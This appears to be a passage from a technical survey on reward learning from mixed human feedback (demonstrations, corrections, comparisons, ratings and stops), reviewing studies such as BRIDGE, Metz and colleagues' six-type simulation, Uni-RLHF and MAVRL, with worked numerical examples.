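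The permitted distance from the clone shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Over T rounds of comparisons, the total regret is at most of the order of

√T × √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(nγ)

where γ is the lowest probability of any state and action that the demonstrator ever visits. With T = 100 and γ = 0.01, this expression falls from about 47 for 10 demonstrations to about 6 for 1,000.

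The bound assumes that the demonstrator follows the best policy for the reward that the comparisons reflect. Under this assumption, comparisons only make up for a shortage of demonstrations, so the result does not support using them to improve on a flawed demonstrator. If the demonstrator is consistently wrong, collecting more demonstrations can make matters worse, because the permitted set shrinks around the wrong policy and may exclude the best one.

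Random mistakes weaken the method in a different way, by making the demonstrations rule out fewer policies. In a small grid world with 1,000 demonstrations, 8% of the candidate policies remained in the permitted set when the demonstrations had no errors, 66% when 10% of the demonstrated actions were random, and 95% when 20% were random.

Macuglia and colleagues found that BRIDGE had lower total regret than cloning alone or comparisons alone in two small discrete tasks and two simulated robot tasks. The robot tests favoured BRIDGE because the researchers built the candidate policies by making small or large random changes to the cloned policy, so BRIDGE could discard many of the poor ones before requesting any comparisons.

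### Turning demonstrations and corrections into comparisons

Mehta and Losey use demonstrations, corrections and comparisons to train one reward model for a robot arm. Their method converts every input into pairs of trajectories:

- A demonstration should score higher than smooth, random distortions of itself.
- A correction should score higher than the part of the robot's path that it replaced, and higher than distortions of the correction.
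- A comparison or ranking already consists of such pairs.

Each pair contributes a Bradley-Terry cross-entropy, and the total loss is a plain sum:

L = L_demonstrations + L_corrections + L_comparisons

Designers can change the balance by generating more pairs for one type, but Mehta and Losey gave all three types equal importance. This choice is not neutral, because it assumes the same β for a shaky demonstration as for a careful comparison. The distortions also produce false labels if the demonstration is slightly flawed. For example, if the teacher swings the chair leg a little too wide, some of the distorted paths will be better than the original.

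Three separate neural networks train on the same pairs, and the robot uses their average score. When the robot asks for a comparison, it looks for two paths that the networks rank differently, each with high confidence. An optimiser then finds the path with the highest score. This avoids the trial and error of reinforcement learning, which could be dangerous with a person beside the arm.

Another test compared the neural networks with DemPref, using one demonstration and ten comparisons from each of 500 simulated people. DemPref did better when it had all three relevant features. When one was missing, its regret rose with further comparisons, because it could use only the two features it had to explain the answers. The neural networks, which received no features, ended with lower regret. Even accurate feedback can mislead a learner if its candidate rewards leave out something the person cares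 about.

In the user study, 15 people taught a physical robot arm to carry a cup close to a table, to keep its distance from the user, or to scoop and pour. Five people taught each task, and each person used four methods, giving six inputs to each method. Mehta and Losey's method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. A version of the Atari method received two demonstrations and four comparisons. Behavioural cloning and an adversarial method that infers a reward from demonstrations each received six demonstrations.

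The three-type mixture had significantly lower regret than the Atari and adversarial methods on all three tasks, but significantly lower regret than cloning only on the task of keeping a distance. Participants rated the mixture the best learner, but they didn't find it significantly easier to use than the other methods or report liking the variety of feedback more. The methods differed in their algorithms as well as their feedback, so the study doesn't show that mixing feedback caused the lower regret. The Atari method, for example, was designed for thousands of comparisons but received only four.

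### Separating the mixture from the extra data

Many of these experiments give the mixture more feedback than the single type it is compared with. BRIDGE, for example, used demonstrations in addition to the comparisons that its baseline used. Any improvement may therefore come from having more feedback rather than from combining different types.

Ibarz and colleagues measured how much human time demonstrations and comparisons took. At their rates, the Q\*bert demonstrations took about 84 minutes and 1,133 comparisons took about 91 minutes. The policy trained on both beat one trained on 6,800 comparisons alone, which would take about nine hours. They report that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Enduro, however, the tester spent about 47 minutes on demonstrations that lowered the score.

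The time saved is strong evidence for combining demonstrations with comparisons, but much of the benefit didn't come from learning the reward from both. In the Q\*bert result, the demonstrations trained only the policy. They improved the reward model at most indirectly, by giving the judge better play to compare.

Mehta and Losey tested mixtures within the reward model, keeping the number of inputs fixed at six. Fifteen simulated people taught the arm two tasks, using each feedback type alone and in every combination. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to significantly lower regret than any single type or pair of types. This is the most direct evidence among these studies that a mixture can be better than the same number of inputs of one type.

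But adding a second type of feedback didn't always help, as three corrections and three comparisons did worse than six corrections. Timing may also explain some of the differences, because the robot received all its demonstrations before it first updated, whereas each correction responded to the robot's latest attempt. Equal numbers of inputs don't mean equal effort either, and the mixture probably took less work than six demonstrations and more than six comparisons.

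In both the Atari time estimates and this simulation, the comparisons came from simulated judges who knew the true reward and had no systematic bias, so the results don't show whether demonstrations can correct biased comparisons. The study by Palan and colleagues is more relevant to the opposite case, because real people gave clumsy demonstrations and comparisons seemed to make up for them. But no participant trained the robot with comparisons alone, so the study doesn't show whether adding the one demonstration made the results better or worse.

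## Six feedback types tested separately and averaged

Mehta and Losey's robots each received only six inputs, so their study couldn't show how each feedback type performs when labels are plentiful. In a much larger test, Metz and colleagues simulated six types of feedback in ten environments, trained a separate reward model on each type, and then averaged the models' predictions. A program with access to the true reward produced every label, so the results show how well reward models learn from ideal labels and artificially noisy ones, but not what errors people make.

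Six of the environments simulate robots in the physics engine MuJoCo: a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a two-legged walker (Walker2d), a snake-like swimmer (Swimmer), a four-legged robot (Ant), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a humanoid (Humanoid). In the seventh, from the Meta-World benchmark, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. The other three are driving tasks from HighwayEnv, set on a highway, at a merge and at a roundabout.

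### How a program produces six kinds of label

In each environment, the researchers trained five agents on the true reward and kept the best four as experts. They then recorded 20 saved versions of these agents from different stages of training, so the data ranged from clumsy to skilled. They drew 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps from the recordings. They did this five times to get five datasets per environment, and averaged the main results over five random seeds.

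| Feedback type | How the program makes a label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of segment returns into ten bands of equal width and scores the segment from 1 to 10 | Squared error |
| Comparison | Prefers the segment with the higher return, skipping pairs whose returns differ by less than a tenth of a standard deviation | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | Runs the experts from a segment's starting state and keeps the best run, which wins against random behaviour | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |
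| Correction | Takes the same expert run, which wins against the original segment | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |
| Description | Sorts all recorded states and actions into 10,000 clusters and gives each cluster's average state and action its average true reward | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Prefers whichever of two random clusters has the higher average reward | Bradley-Terry cross-entropy |

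These six types come from only three sources of information. Ratings and comparisons depend on segment returns, and both kinds of description depend on the clusters' average rewards. Demonstrations and corrections use the same winning runs and differ only in the loser each run is paired with. The program discards an expert run if it scores no better than the original segment.

The loss for ratings is squared error, which treats every step on the scale as the same amount of reward. That holds here because the bands are equally wide. If returns range from 0 to 200, each band is 20 wide, and a segment with a return of 130 gets a 7. It may not hold for ratings given by people.

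Metz and colleagues also tried rating segments by regret, as people may do, using the experts' estimates of future reward. In the MuJoCo tasks, this ranked segments in nearly the same order as rating by return, so they used returns in the main experiments. The choice would matter more in tasks with rare rewards, where most short segments have a return of zero.

### Results for each type alone

With noise-free labels, some feedback types produced agents as good as the experts in three of the environments. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant, the agents did significantly worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In most environments, at least one other feedback type matched or beat comparisons.

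This is good evidence that comparisons aren't inherently the best training signal for a reward model. But 10,000 labels is a lot for one task, given that Christiano and colleagues used 900 to teach a backflip. When Metz and colleagues trained on smaller random samples of the labels, performance fell for every type, noticeably for ratings and descriptions but relatively little for comparisons. Comparisons may still be a sensible choice when human labels are scarce.

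The test with fewer labels may be unfair to descriptions, though. The researchers kept a random subset of the 10,000 small clusters, which leaves part of the data uncovered. Somebody who could collect only 1,000 descriptions would sort the data into 1,000 larger clusters, which would cover all of it, but more coarsely.

All the reward models stayed fixed while the agents trained, an approach that had done badly when Ibarz and colleagues tried it on Atari exploration games. Metz and colleagues didn't expect their agents to do much better than the experts, since the reward models hadn't been trained on better-than-expert behaviour. A fixed dataset also removes one of the main attractions of corrections, that a person can respond to the robot's latest mistake.

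### Why the simulation favours descriptions

The advantage of descriptions probably comes largely from how the program makes them. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, so each cluster averages the true rewards of about 50 steps. Together, the descriptions are a compressed copy of the true reward, and looking up the nearest cluster could almost replace the neural network.

A rating is much less specific than a description because it gives one number for up to 50 steps, and the reward model must infer which steps account for it. If the runner stumbles for ten steps and sprints for forty, a rating of 7 doesn't show where the stumble happened, whereas a description assigns stumbling its own value.

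Exact values can't be the whole explanation, because descriptive preferences also did well, and they contain only the order of two clusters. Both types of feedback are judgements of a single typical state and action, which may matter more than whether the judgement is a number or a choice.

People would probably struggle to give feedback in this form. A state and action in HalfCheetah together consist of 23 numbers, for joint angles, velocities and motor forces. The average of several postures may not be one the robot can take. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions are difficult to collect in practice, and point to earlier work in which people used visual aids to judge clusters of states. A person can more easily say that the robot should keep its back level, but a developer would then have to work out which states this covers and how much reward to give them.

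### Noise that sometimes helped

To make the labels less perfect, the researchers disturbed the rewards behind them. They wanted one noise level, here called ν, to mean roughly the same for every type. (They write it as β, but it has the opposite meaning to the rationality coefficient, since a higher value makes feedback less reliable.)

For ratings, the program draws a new score from a normal distribution centred on the original score, with a standard deviation of 10ν, truncated at 1 and 10. It treats descriptions the same way, but uses the range of cluster rewards instead of the rating scale. For comparisons, it adds noise to the returns and reverses the label if their order changes, so labels flip more often when the returns are close. Metz and colleagues note that this may underestimate human error, because people also misclick and misunderstand the task. For demonstrations, the program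 adds noise to the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulator, so a noisy demonstration may be physically impossible.

With these cut-offs, the noise pulls every score towards the middle of the scale by nearly the same proportion. At ν = 0.5, a segment with a true rating of 10 gets 6.6 on average, because the noise can only lower its score. A true 8 gets 6.1, and a true 1 gets 4.4. A reward model that averages over many such labels learns something close to the true ratings, with the differences between them shrunk by about three quarters. In a task with episodes of fixed length, such as HalfCheetah, this shrinking doesn't change the best policy. Some of the robustness in these experiments may therefore come from the type of noise rather than the type of feedback.

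Noise generally lowered the correlation between the learned and true rewards. The correlation fell most for ratings and comparisons and was more stable for descriptions. It changed little for demonstrations, but it was low to begin with. The trained agents' performance often held up surprisingly well even when the reward models were much less accurate, although it dropped more in Swimmer than in Hopper or HalfCheetah. These results are averages over only three seeds per noise level.

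Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it works like *label smoothing*, which trains a network on slightly uncertain labels to prevent overconfidence. With error-free labels, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, however similar the segments are. If 10% of labels for similar pairs point the other way, the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, and if 40% do, it is lowest at 0.4. The reward model then concentrates on pairs that really differ.

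How the program selects pairs could explain why corrections benefited most. It excludes comparisons between segments with almost equal returns but keeps any correction that improves on the original, however slightly. When the original comes from a nearly fully trained expert, the improvement may be tiny, yet the noise-free label marks the correction as certainly better.

Alternatively, the noise might have given the reward model information that the clean labels left out. Skalse and colleagues showed that the pattern of mistakes can reveal the size of a gap, which errorless choices do not reveal. Flipping the same share of labels at random, regardless of the gap, could separate the two explanations. If agents still improved, label smoothing would be the better explanation.

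### Poor correlation and good agents

In the MuJoCo tasks, most feedback types produced reward models that correlated well with the true reward. Demonstrations and corrections did not, because their labels depend on what the experts do. But correlation was a poor guide to how well an agent would perform. In Ant, reward models correlated closely with the true reward, yet the agents still fell short. In Humanoid, correlations were lower, but agents came close to the experts, notably with the reward model trained on demonstrations.

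Potential shaping can produce such a mismatch because it can reverse the correlation without changing the best policy. The data on which researchers measure the correlation also matter. A reward model may be accurate on recorded segments but wrong about the new behaviour an agent finds during training, which could explain the disappointing results in Ant.

The Humanoid result probably has a simpler cause as well. The standard version of this task gives the robot 5 points for each step it stays upright, for up to 1,000 steps per episode. A humanoid that only kept its balance would score about 5,000 points, while the five trained experts averaged about 5,800. Because this bonus is the same on almost every recorded step, it hardly affects a correlation calculated step by step. An agent could therefore learn to balance, and so get most of the points, from a reward model with a low correlation.

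Demonstrations are well suited to teaching that skill. Training treats each expert run as better than random behaviour, and a humanoid that moves at random soon falls over, so the reward model learns to tell staying up from falling. It learns much less about the difference between good and mediocre walking. In Ant, staying upright earns only 1 point per step, or about 1,000 of the roughly 4,000 points the experts scored, so an agent also has to learn to run well.

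A feedback type that correlates weakly with the true reward may therefore still train a good agent, at least in a task where avoiding disaster earns most of the reward.

### Averaging the six reward models

Metz and colleagues then combined the six reward models without training a new one. The models' outputs have different scales, so they first standardised each output by subtracting its running mean and dividing by its running standard deviation. The simplest combination is the plain average of the six results.

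The second version gives more weight to models that seem certain. Each reward model contains four partly overlapping sub-networks, and the spread of their predictions, σᵢ, serves as a measure of uncertainty. If μᵢ is the prediction of model i for a state and action, the combined reward is

μ̂ = Σ (μᵢ / σᵢ) / Σ (1 / σᵢ)

Suppose the comparison model predicts 1 with a spread of 0.2, and the correction model predicts −0.5 with a spread of 0.5. Their weights are 5 and 2, so the combined reward is (5 − 1)/7 ≈ 0.57, compared with a plain average of 0.25.

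In HalfCheetah, the combination of all six types matched the best single type and did significantly better than the average of the single types. In Walker2d, it did no better than that average and sometimes worse. The HalfCheetah result has some practical value, because a developer who averages the types doesn't need to know in advance which is best. But the combination only matched the best type despite using six sets of 10,000 labels, while each single type used one.

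Uncertainty weighting didn't solve the problem, and Metz and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty estimates were poorly calibrated. Better calibration still wouldn't fix the problem of biased feedback, because the spread among sub-networks reflects how much the data leaves open, not whether the labels are right. Sub-networks trained on the same biased labels will tend to make similar predictions, so their spread is small and the biased model gets a large weight.

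Weights that change from state to state can also do harm even when every reward model is correct. In the earlier chair example, the original reward gives 0 for lining up the leg, 10 for then attaching it and 5 for forcing it in. The shaped reward gives 9, 0 and 5. Both make lining up first the best policy, and so does their plain average, which gives 4.5, 5 and 5. But if the original-reward model gets 90% of the weight for lining up and the shaped-reward model gets 90% for attaching, the combined rewards for those steps are 0.9 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, lining up first then returns only 1.8, so the robot forces the leg in, which returns 5.

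Standardising rewards carries its own risk in tasks that end when the robot falls. If the reward per step is 1 for standing and 3 for walking, subtracting a mean of 2 changes the reward for standing to −1. A robot that hasn't yet learned to walk would then get a higher total reward by falling over at once. But the single-type agents in Walker2d also trained on standardised rewards, so this can't be the main reason the average did poorly there.

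A preliminary experiment tested combinations of five feedback types, leaving out descriptive preferences. It used an older version of HalfCheetah, labels for single steps instead of segments, and four training runs per condition. Every pair without corrections did better than either of its types alone, and some pairs did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Mixtures with corrections did worse, whether they contained two, three or four types.

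Corrections were also the weakest feedback type on their own in this experiment, so the practical advice amounts to leaving out the worst type. Researchers who can score each agent by the true reward can do this easily, but a developer with only human feedback would first have to find out which type is worst.

The gains from the other pairs may not come entirely from mixing types either. In the same preliminary setting, replacing one network with an ensemble trained on the same type of feedback greatly improved the agents that learned from comparisons or descriptions, but made the agents that learned from the other three types worse. Averaging several networks can therefore have a large effect without any mixing. A fairer test would compare each mixed pair with two reward models trained on separate sets of labels of the same type.

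Even a fair version of this test would not show whether one feedback type can correct the bias of another. The program generates all feedback from the true reward or from experts trained on it, and adds random errors to each type separately. No simulated rater has a bias that affects several types, such as preferring a showy gait in both ratings and comparisons. Averaging is most likely to work when errors are unrelated, so its failure in Walker2d is more worrying than the same failure would be with human labels. The averaging itself may be part of the problem, since Baur and colleagues later did better by inferring one reward from all types jointly.

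### Collecting several types from people

Software for collecting such feedback from people already existed when this study appeared. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) describes a configurable web interface in which one person can give several types of feedback on the same recordings. Users give ratings with a slider and rank episodes by dragging them into order. To correct an agent, they pick a moment in an episode and enter a better action. They use the same controls to give demonstrations, and a brush to highlight the parts of an image that matter.

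The interface stores all of this in a common format, along with timestamps and user identities. Researchers can let people choose how to respond, or ask for several types of feedback on the same episode and check one against another. They can also repeat questions during a session to see whether reliability changes. The designers suggest splitting the rationality coefficient into contributions from the feedback type, the task, the stage of training and the person. They had not yet run a large user study when they published the design.

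Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, built a platform that supports five types of feedback: comparisons, ratings, comparisons on separate attributes such as speed and stride length, boxes drawn around important objects, and marks at key moments. They hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning and collected labels for 30 tasks. But their large experiments used only comparisons, and their smaller ones tested attributes and key moments, so the results don't show what happens when feedback types are combined.

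They are still useful for judging simulated feedback, because Yuan and colleagues trained agents on both human comparisons and comparisons from a program that knew the task's reward. The table shows some of their results, each averaged over three seeds. IQL and TD3BC are algorithms that learn from recorded behaviour.

| Task and measure | Trained on the task's own reward | Simulated comparisons | Human comparisons |
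|---|---|---|---|
| Three driving tasks, success rate | 70% | 63% | 71% |
| Breakout, score | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Pong, score | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Nine MuJoCo datasets with IQL, expert = 100 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| Nine MuJoCo datasets with TD3BC, expert = 100 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 |

Human labels did as well as or better than simulated ones in most of these rows. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a program comparing short clips by their reward can be short-sighted, while people consider the whole situation. In the driving tasks, human feedback also produced more cautious agents that followed the rules.

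As the last row shows, such comparisons can reverse when the reward network changes. The MuJoCo figures in the table come from a simple network. With a transformer, which can take earlier steps into account, TD3BC scored 71.8 with human labels and 63.3 with simulated ones. The choice of network mattered about as much as whether a person or a program gave the feedback.

The human labels also went through extensive quality control. Workers saw five examples that experts had labelled and explained, and the researchers discarded work that disagreed too often with a set of expert answers. In one driving task, these measures raised agreement with experts to 98%. Such filtering removes careless answers but can also remove sincere disagreement with the experts, so these labels may vary less than ordinary feedback.

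Newer studies with people help check the assumptions about noise. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people with experience of reinforcement learning judged robot behaviour through two interfaces. They chose wrongly about 13% of the time when comparing ordinary pairs and 11% when they could explore and compare groups of behaviours, although the study was too small to establish a difference. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 5% because half of all random picks are right. Both rates in the 2025 study are more than double that.

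Human ratings also differ from simulated ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated simulated robots and often gave different scores to runs with similar returns, which a program that sorts returns into bands would rarely do. Agents trained on the human ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. This supports the finding by Metz and colleagues that agents can tolerate quite inaccurate labels, at least when they learn from one feedback type at a time.

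To test whether the errors of two feedback types coincide, researchers need both types on the same material. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) includes both for chatbot answers, with 18,750 human ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Twenty-five people rated each answer, and for some answers their scores varied widely. With that many raters, researchers can estimate how much of a disagreement between ratings and comparisons is random and how much remains after averaging. Metz and colleagues, by contrast, had to choose the size and shape of the errors themselves.

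## One reward inferred from all types at once

Metz and colleagues trained six reward models separately and averaged them, so either the mix of feedback or the averaging could explain their poor result in Walker2d. Baur and colleagues trained a single reward model on comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each type. Their method, MAVRL (Multi-feedback Amortized Variational Reward Learning), did better than averaging. But with the total number of labels fixed, using all four types did much worse on small grids than using a good pair of types.

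### How the method works

Bayes' theorem gives a probability for every candidate reward, but there are far too many candidates to calculate every probability. MAVRL instead uses *variational inference*, which adjusts a distribution from a simple family until it is close to the true posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the underlying method, AVRIL, for demonstrations alone.

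MAVRL has two neural networks. The *reward encoder* takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward there. The other network estimates Q-values. Training repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks some feedback of each type and looks up the states and actions it concerns.
2. For each state and action, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The learner samples a reward, μ + σε, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
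3. For comparisons and ratings, the learner adds up the sampled rewards and puts the return into the Bradley-Terry or ordered logit formula. For demonstrations and stops, it uses the second network's Q-values.
4. It adjusts both networks, and the cutpoints for ratings, to raise a single objective:

log-likelihood of the feedback − λ_KL D_KL(learned distribution ‖ prior) + λ_TD × (agreement between rewards and Q-values)

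With λ_KL = 1, the first two terms are the *evidence lower bound*. The evidence is the probability of the feedback averaged over all possible rewards. Its logarithm equals the bound plus the divergence between the learned distribution and the true posterior. The evidence is fixed, so raising the bound reduces this divergence.

The prior gives every reward a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Moving one reward to a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a divergence penalty of 2.3 units, so the encoder reduces the variance only where this fits the feedback well enough to offset the penalty. A large variance therefore marks places that the feedback doesn't cover.

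The third term is needed because demonstrations and stops train only the Q-values directly. Suppose a recording contains action a in state s, followed by action a′ in state s′. The Q-values then imply a reward of

δ = Q(s, a) − γ Q(s′, a′)

and the objective rises when the encoder gives δ a high probability. In the chair example, with γ = 0.9, lining up the leg has a Q-value of 9 and attaching it has 10. The implied reward for lining up is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is correct.

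This calculation goes wrong if the recorded a′ is a poor action. Suppose the arm lines up the leg and then puts it back on the table. Putting it back has a Q-value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the implied reward for lining up becomes 9 − 0.9 × 8.1 ≈ 1.7. The likelihoods for demonstrations and stops need optimal Q-values, which assume that the best action comes next, but many recordings in the grid experiments came from random behaviour. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) uses the value of the best next action instead, though it learns only from demonstrations.

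### Weights that nobody sets by hand

MAVRL doesn't need a hand-set weight for each feedback type because every type contributes a log-likelihood, and log-likelihoods have the same units. But the assumed noise parameters still determine much of the weighting. Baur and colleagues overstate this in a summary for non-specialists, where they write that the model determines by itself how much each type should count.

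In the grids, one demonstrated step can cancel 20 comparisons, even though β was only twice as high for demonstrations (10) as for comparisons (5). This is because the comparisons concerned the average reward per step in segments of ten steps. If one segment's total return is 1 higher than another's, its average is 0.1 higher, so the log-odds that a person prefers it are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If one action's Q-value is 1 higher than another's, the log-odds that a demonstrator chooses it over the other are 10.

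That weight is right if demonstrators are that reliable. A developer who guesses the two values of β is in effect setting the weights by hand. Baur and colleagues note that a learner could also infer the noise parameters, but they fixed β in advance in their experiments.

The published objective also averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type before adding the types together, whereas Bayes' theorem would sum the log-likelihoods of all the labels. Taken literally, this gives a single demonstration as much weight as a set of 64 comparisons, in addition to the difference in β. The settings tuned for one experiment include an "importance weighting" switch, which may correct this.

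λ_TD affects some feedback types more than others. Demonstrations and stops influence the reward encoder only through the third term, so they would have no effect on it if λ_TD were zero. The researchers tuned λ_TD for each task and mixture, and report that performance was stable over a broad range of values.

### What the four types contributed

Baur and colleagues plotted the rewards learned from each type of feedback on 10-by-10 grids. Two demonstrations gave confident estimates along the demonstrated route and left most of the grid uncertain. With 256 comparisons, the learner covered more of the grid but sometimes gave high rewards to squares that only led to good ones. With 128 ratings, it reliably found the goal but learned little about the surrounding squares. Stops showed which areas were bad, without showing where to go instead.

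The main experiment scored the policies that these rewards produced. A score of 100 matches a near-optimal policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour. In each grid, the learner could use 64 comparisons, one demonstration, 64 ratings and 256 stops. It could use more of most feedback types in the other tasks, which were swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander).

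| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 90.0 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
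| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 105.6 | 93.5 |

Combining all four types beat using any one type alone on the three grids, but not on the other tasks. The best evidence that types complement each other is from the trap grid, where demonstrations and stops each scored about 46 alone and 84.9 together. This fits the plots, where demonstrations show a good route and stops show what to avoid.

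Adding another type of feedback sometimes lowered the score. In LunarLander, adding 256 comparisons to 32 demonstrations cut it from 115.7 to 75.6, where a score above 100 means that the policy did better than the reference policy trained on the true reward. The demonstrations were already enough, so the comparisons had little to add. The demonstrations-only policy may have beaten the reference because a reward learned through Q-values gives credit at every step, which makes it easier to train on. Another type of feedback could then spoil this property even if its information is correct. Baur and colleagues don't test this explanation.

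The researchers also measured the EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards on the grids. The four-type mixture had the smallest distance on the cliff grid (0.481) and the trap grid (0.520), and nearly the smallest on the sparse grid (0.383). These distances are still large, since 0.707 means no correlation once shaping is removed and 0.481 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.54. On the cliff grid, the mostly inaccurate reward still produced a near-perfect policy, presumably because it was accurate at the squares that determined the route.

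The most accurate reward didn't always give the best policy. On the sparse grid, the reward learned from comparisons and ratings together had the smallest distance (0.380), but its policy scored 82.3. The reward learned from demonstrations and stops had a distance of 0.442, and its policy scored 100.

### Joint inference against averaging and sampling

Averaging separately trained reward models, much as Metz and colleagues did, scored 94.1 on the sparse grid, 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 in LunarLander. MAVRL scored slightly higher on the sparse grid and much higher on the other three. On the cliff grid, the averaged model did worse than models trained on comparisons, demonstrations or stops alone.

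Baur and colleagues attribute this to the different scales and shaping of the separate models. That can't be the full explanation, because if every model were correct apart from shaping and a positive scale, their plain average would still have the right best policy. A more likely cause is that some models lack relevant feedback for parts of the task. A model trained on one demonstration can only extrapolate the reward far from the demonstrated route, and the average gives this extrapolation as much weight as another model's estimate based on feedback. In joint training, stops or ratings can provide the missing feedback.

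The researchers also compared MAVRL with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws samples from the posterior instead of fitting an approximation to it. MAVRL produced comparable or better policies in under five seconds per grid, while MCMC took about 155. MCMC has to solve the task again for each candidate reward, which makes it impractical for LunarLander, where MAVRL took 47 seconds.

MAVRL can learn good policies and still understate its uncertainty about the reward. Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL, the method it builds on, for keeping only one estimate of the Q-values. Many different Q-values could explain the same demonstrations, so a reward tied to one set of them has much less variance than the true posterior. MAVRL also keeps only one estimate. Its variance may still show which areas have less feedback, but a developer who used it to decide when to stop collecting feedback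 would probably stop too soon.

Their alternative learns a distribution over Q-values, including how they vary together, and calculates the rewards from it. It works directly from screen images in two Atari games. Nobody appears to have combined it with several feedback types yet.

### The same number of labels

In the main grid experiment, the mixture of all four types had 385 labels, while comparisons alone had 64, so more data could explain much of the improvement. Baur and colleagues tested this by fixing the total at 64 labels for each grid, for Acrobot and for CartPole, and at 256 for LunarLander. For each single type, each pair and the full mixture, an automated search tried 125 to 200 configurations to choose how to divide the labels and set up the training.

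| Grid | Best pair, 64 labels | All four types, 64 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 99.1 | 61.9 |
| Sparse rewards | 88.2 | 52.9 |
| Trap | 75.5 | 46.3 |

Using all four types instead of the best pair lowered performance by 29 to 37 points. A single informative type with all 64 labels also often did better than a mixture that divided them among several types. So on the grids, the full mixture's success in the main experiment depended on its extra labels. On the other three tasks, mixtures matched or beat the best single type, and the full mixture was among the top performers.

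Spreading labels thinly across types hurts when a type needs many labels to be useful. In an earlier version of the experiments, ratings alone scored 20 on the sparse grid with 32 labels, 35 with 64 and 75 with 128. A developer who replaces 64 of the 128 ratings with other types of label therefore loses 40 points, which the other labels have to make up. In that version, 128 ratings alone also beat the full mixture of 385 labels, by 75 to 70 on the sparse grid and 92 to 83 on the trap grid.

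The equal-budget scores make four types look worse than they are. A perfect search should have found a four-type mixture about as good as the best pair, because it could have given the other two types almost no labels. Part of the gap therefore arises because a good split among four types is harder to find in the same number of attempts. Choosing the best of six pairs also inflates the pairs' score, though probably not by 30 points on all three grids.

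This excuse is of little use in practice because the search scored each configuration by the true reward. A developer with only human feedback has to choose the split some other way.

Each demonstration also counted as one label in the test, and the search could use up to about 16 demonstrations on a grid. If a demonstration takes ten times as long as a rating, the best mixture for a fixed number of hours might be quite different.

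### When the learner trusts bad feedback

The next test made one type of feedback far less reliable than the learner assumed. For comparisons, the simulated person used β = 0.01, which makes choices almost random, while the learner assumed β = 5. For demonstrations, the true β was 0.1 and the assumed β was 10. Ratings had more noise than the learner assumed, and the supervisor who issued stops was 20 times less ready to intervene than the learner assumed. The table gives the scores on two grids. In the columns for single types, the first number is the score before corruption.

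| Corrupted type | That type alone, cliff | All four, cliff | That type alone, sparse | All four, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59.2 → 46.9 | 90.3 | 80.0 → 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Demonstrations | 80.4 → 15.0 | 38.1 | 95.0 → 9.9 | 50.0 |
| Ratings | 41.1 → 29.6 | 100.0 | 58.8 → 30.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 84.1 → 29.0 | 100.0 | 90.0 → 20.0 | 90.0 |
| Every type | | 43.2 | | 50.0 |

The four-type model kept at least 90% of its performance with corrupted comparisons, ratings or stops, but with a corrupted demonstration it kept 38% on the cliff grid, 50% on the sparse grid and 77% on the trap grid. On the first two grids, corrupting the single demonstration did about as much damage as corrupting all 385 labels.

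The learner would have done better without the demonstration, which misled a reward model that the other types of feedback could have trained well. In the main experiment, the learner scored 91.9 on the cliff grid and 82.3 on the sparse grid with only clean comparisons and ratings.

Baur and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The size of the error in β doesn't explain it, because the learner overestimated β by a factor of 500 for comparisons and only 100 for demonstrations. Three other explanations seem plausible:

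- The assumed β gives each demonstrated step the weight of many comparisons, and averaging within types may increase this weight further.
- Errors in 64 random comparisons partly cancel, but there is no second demonstration to contradict the first.
- No sensible reward fits a set of contradictory comparisons, so they pull the encoder in no particular direction. A single wandering path is easy to fit with a reward that makes wandering worthwhile.

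Repeating the test with 20 equally bad demonstrations, or with a lower assumed β, would help separate these explanations. Until then, it seems wise to assume a low β for any feedback type with only a few labels, and to check whether leaving that type out changes the policy much.

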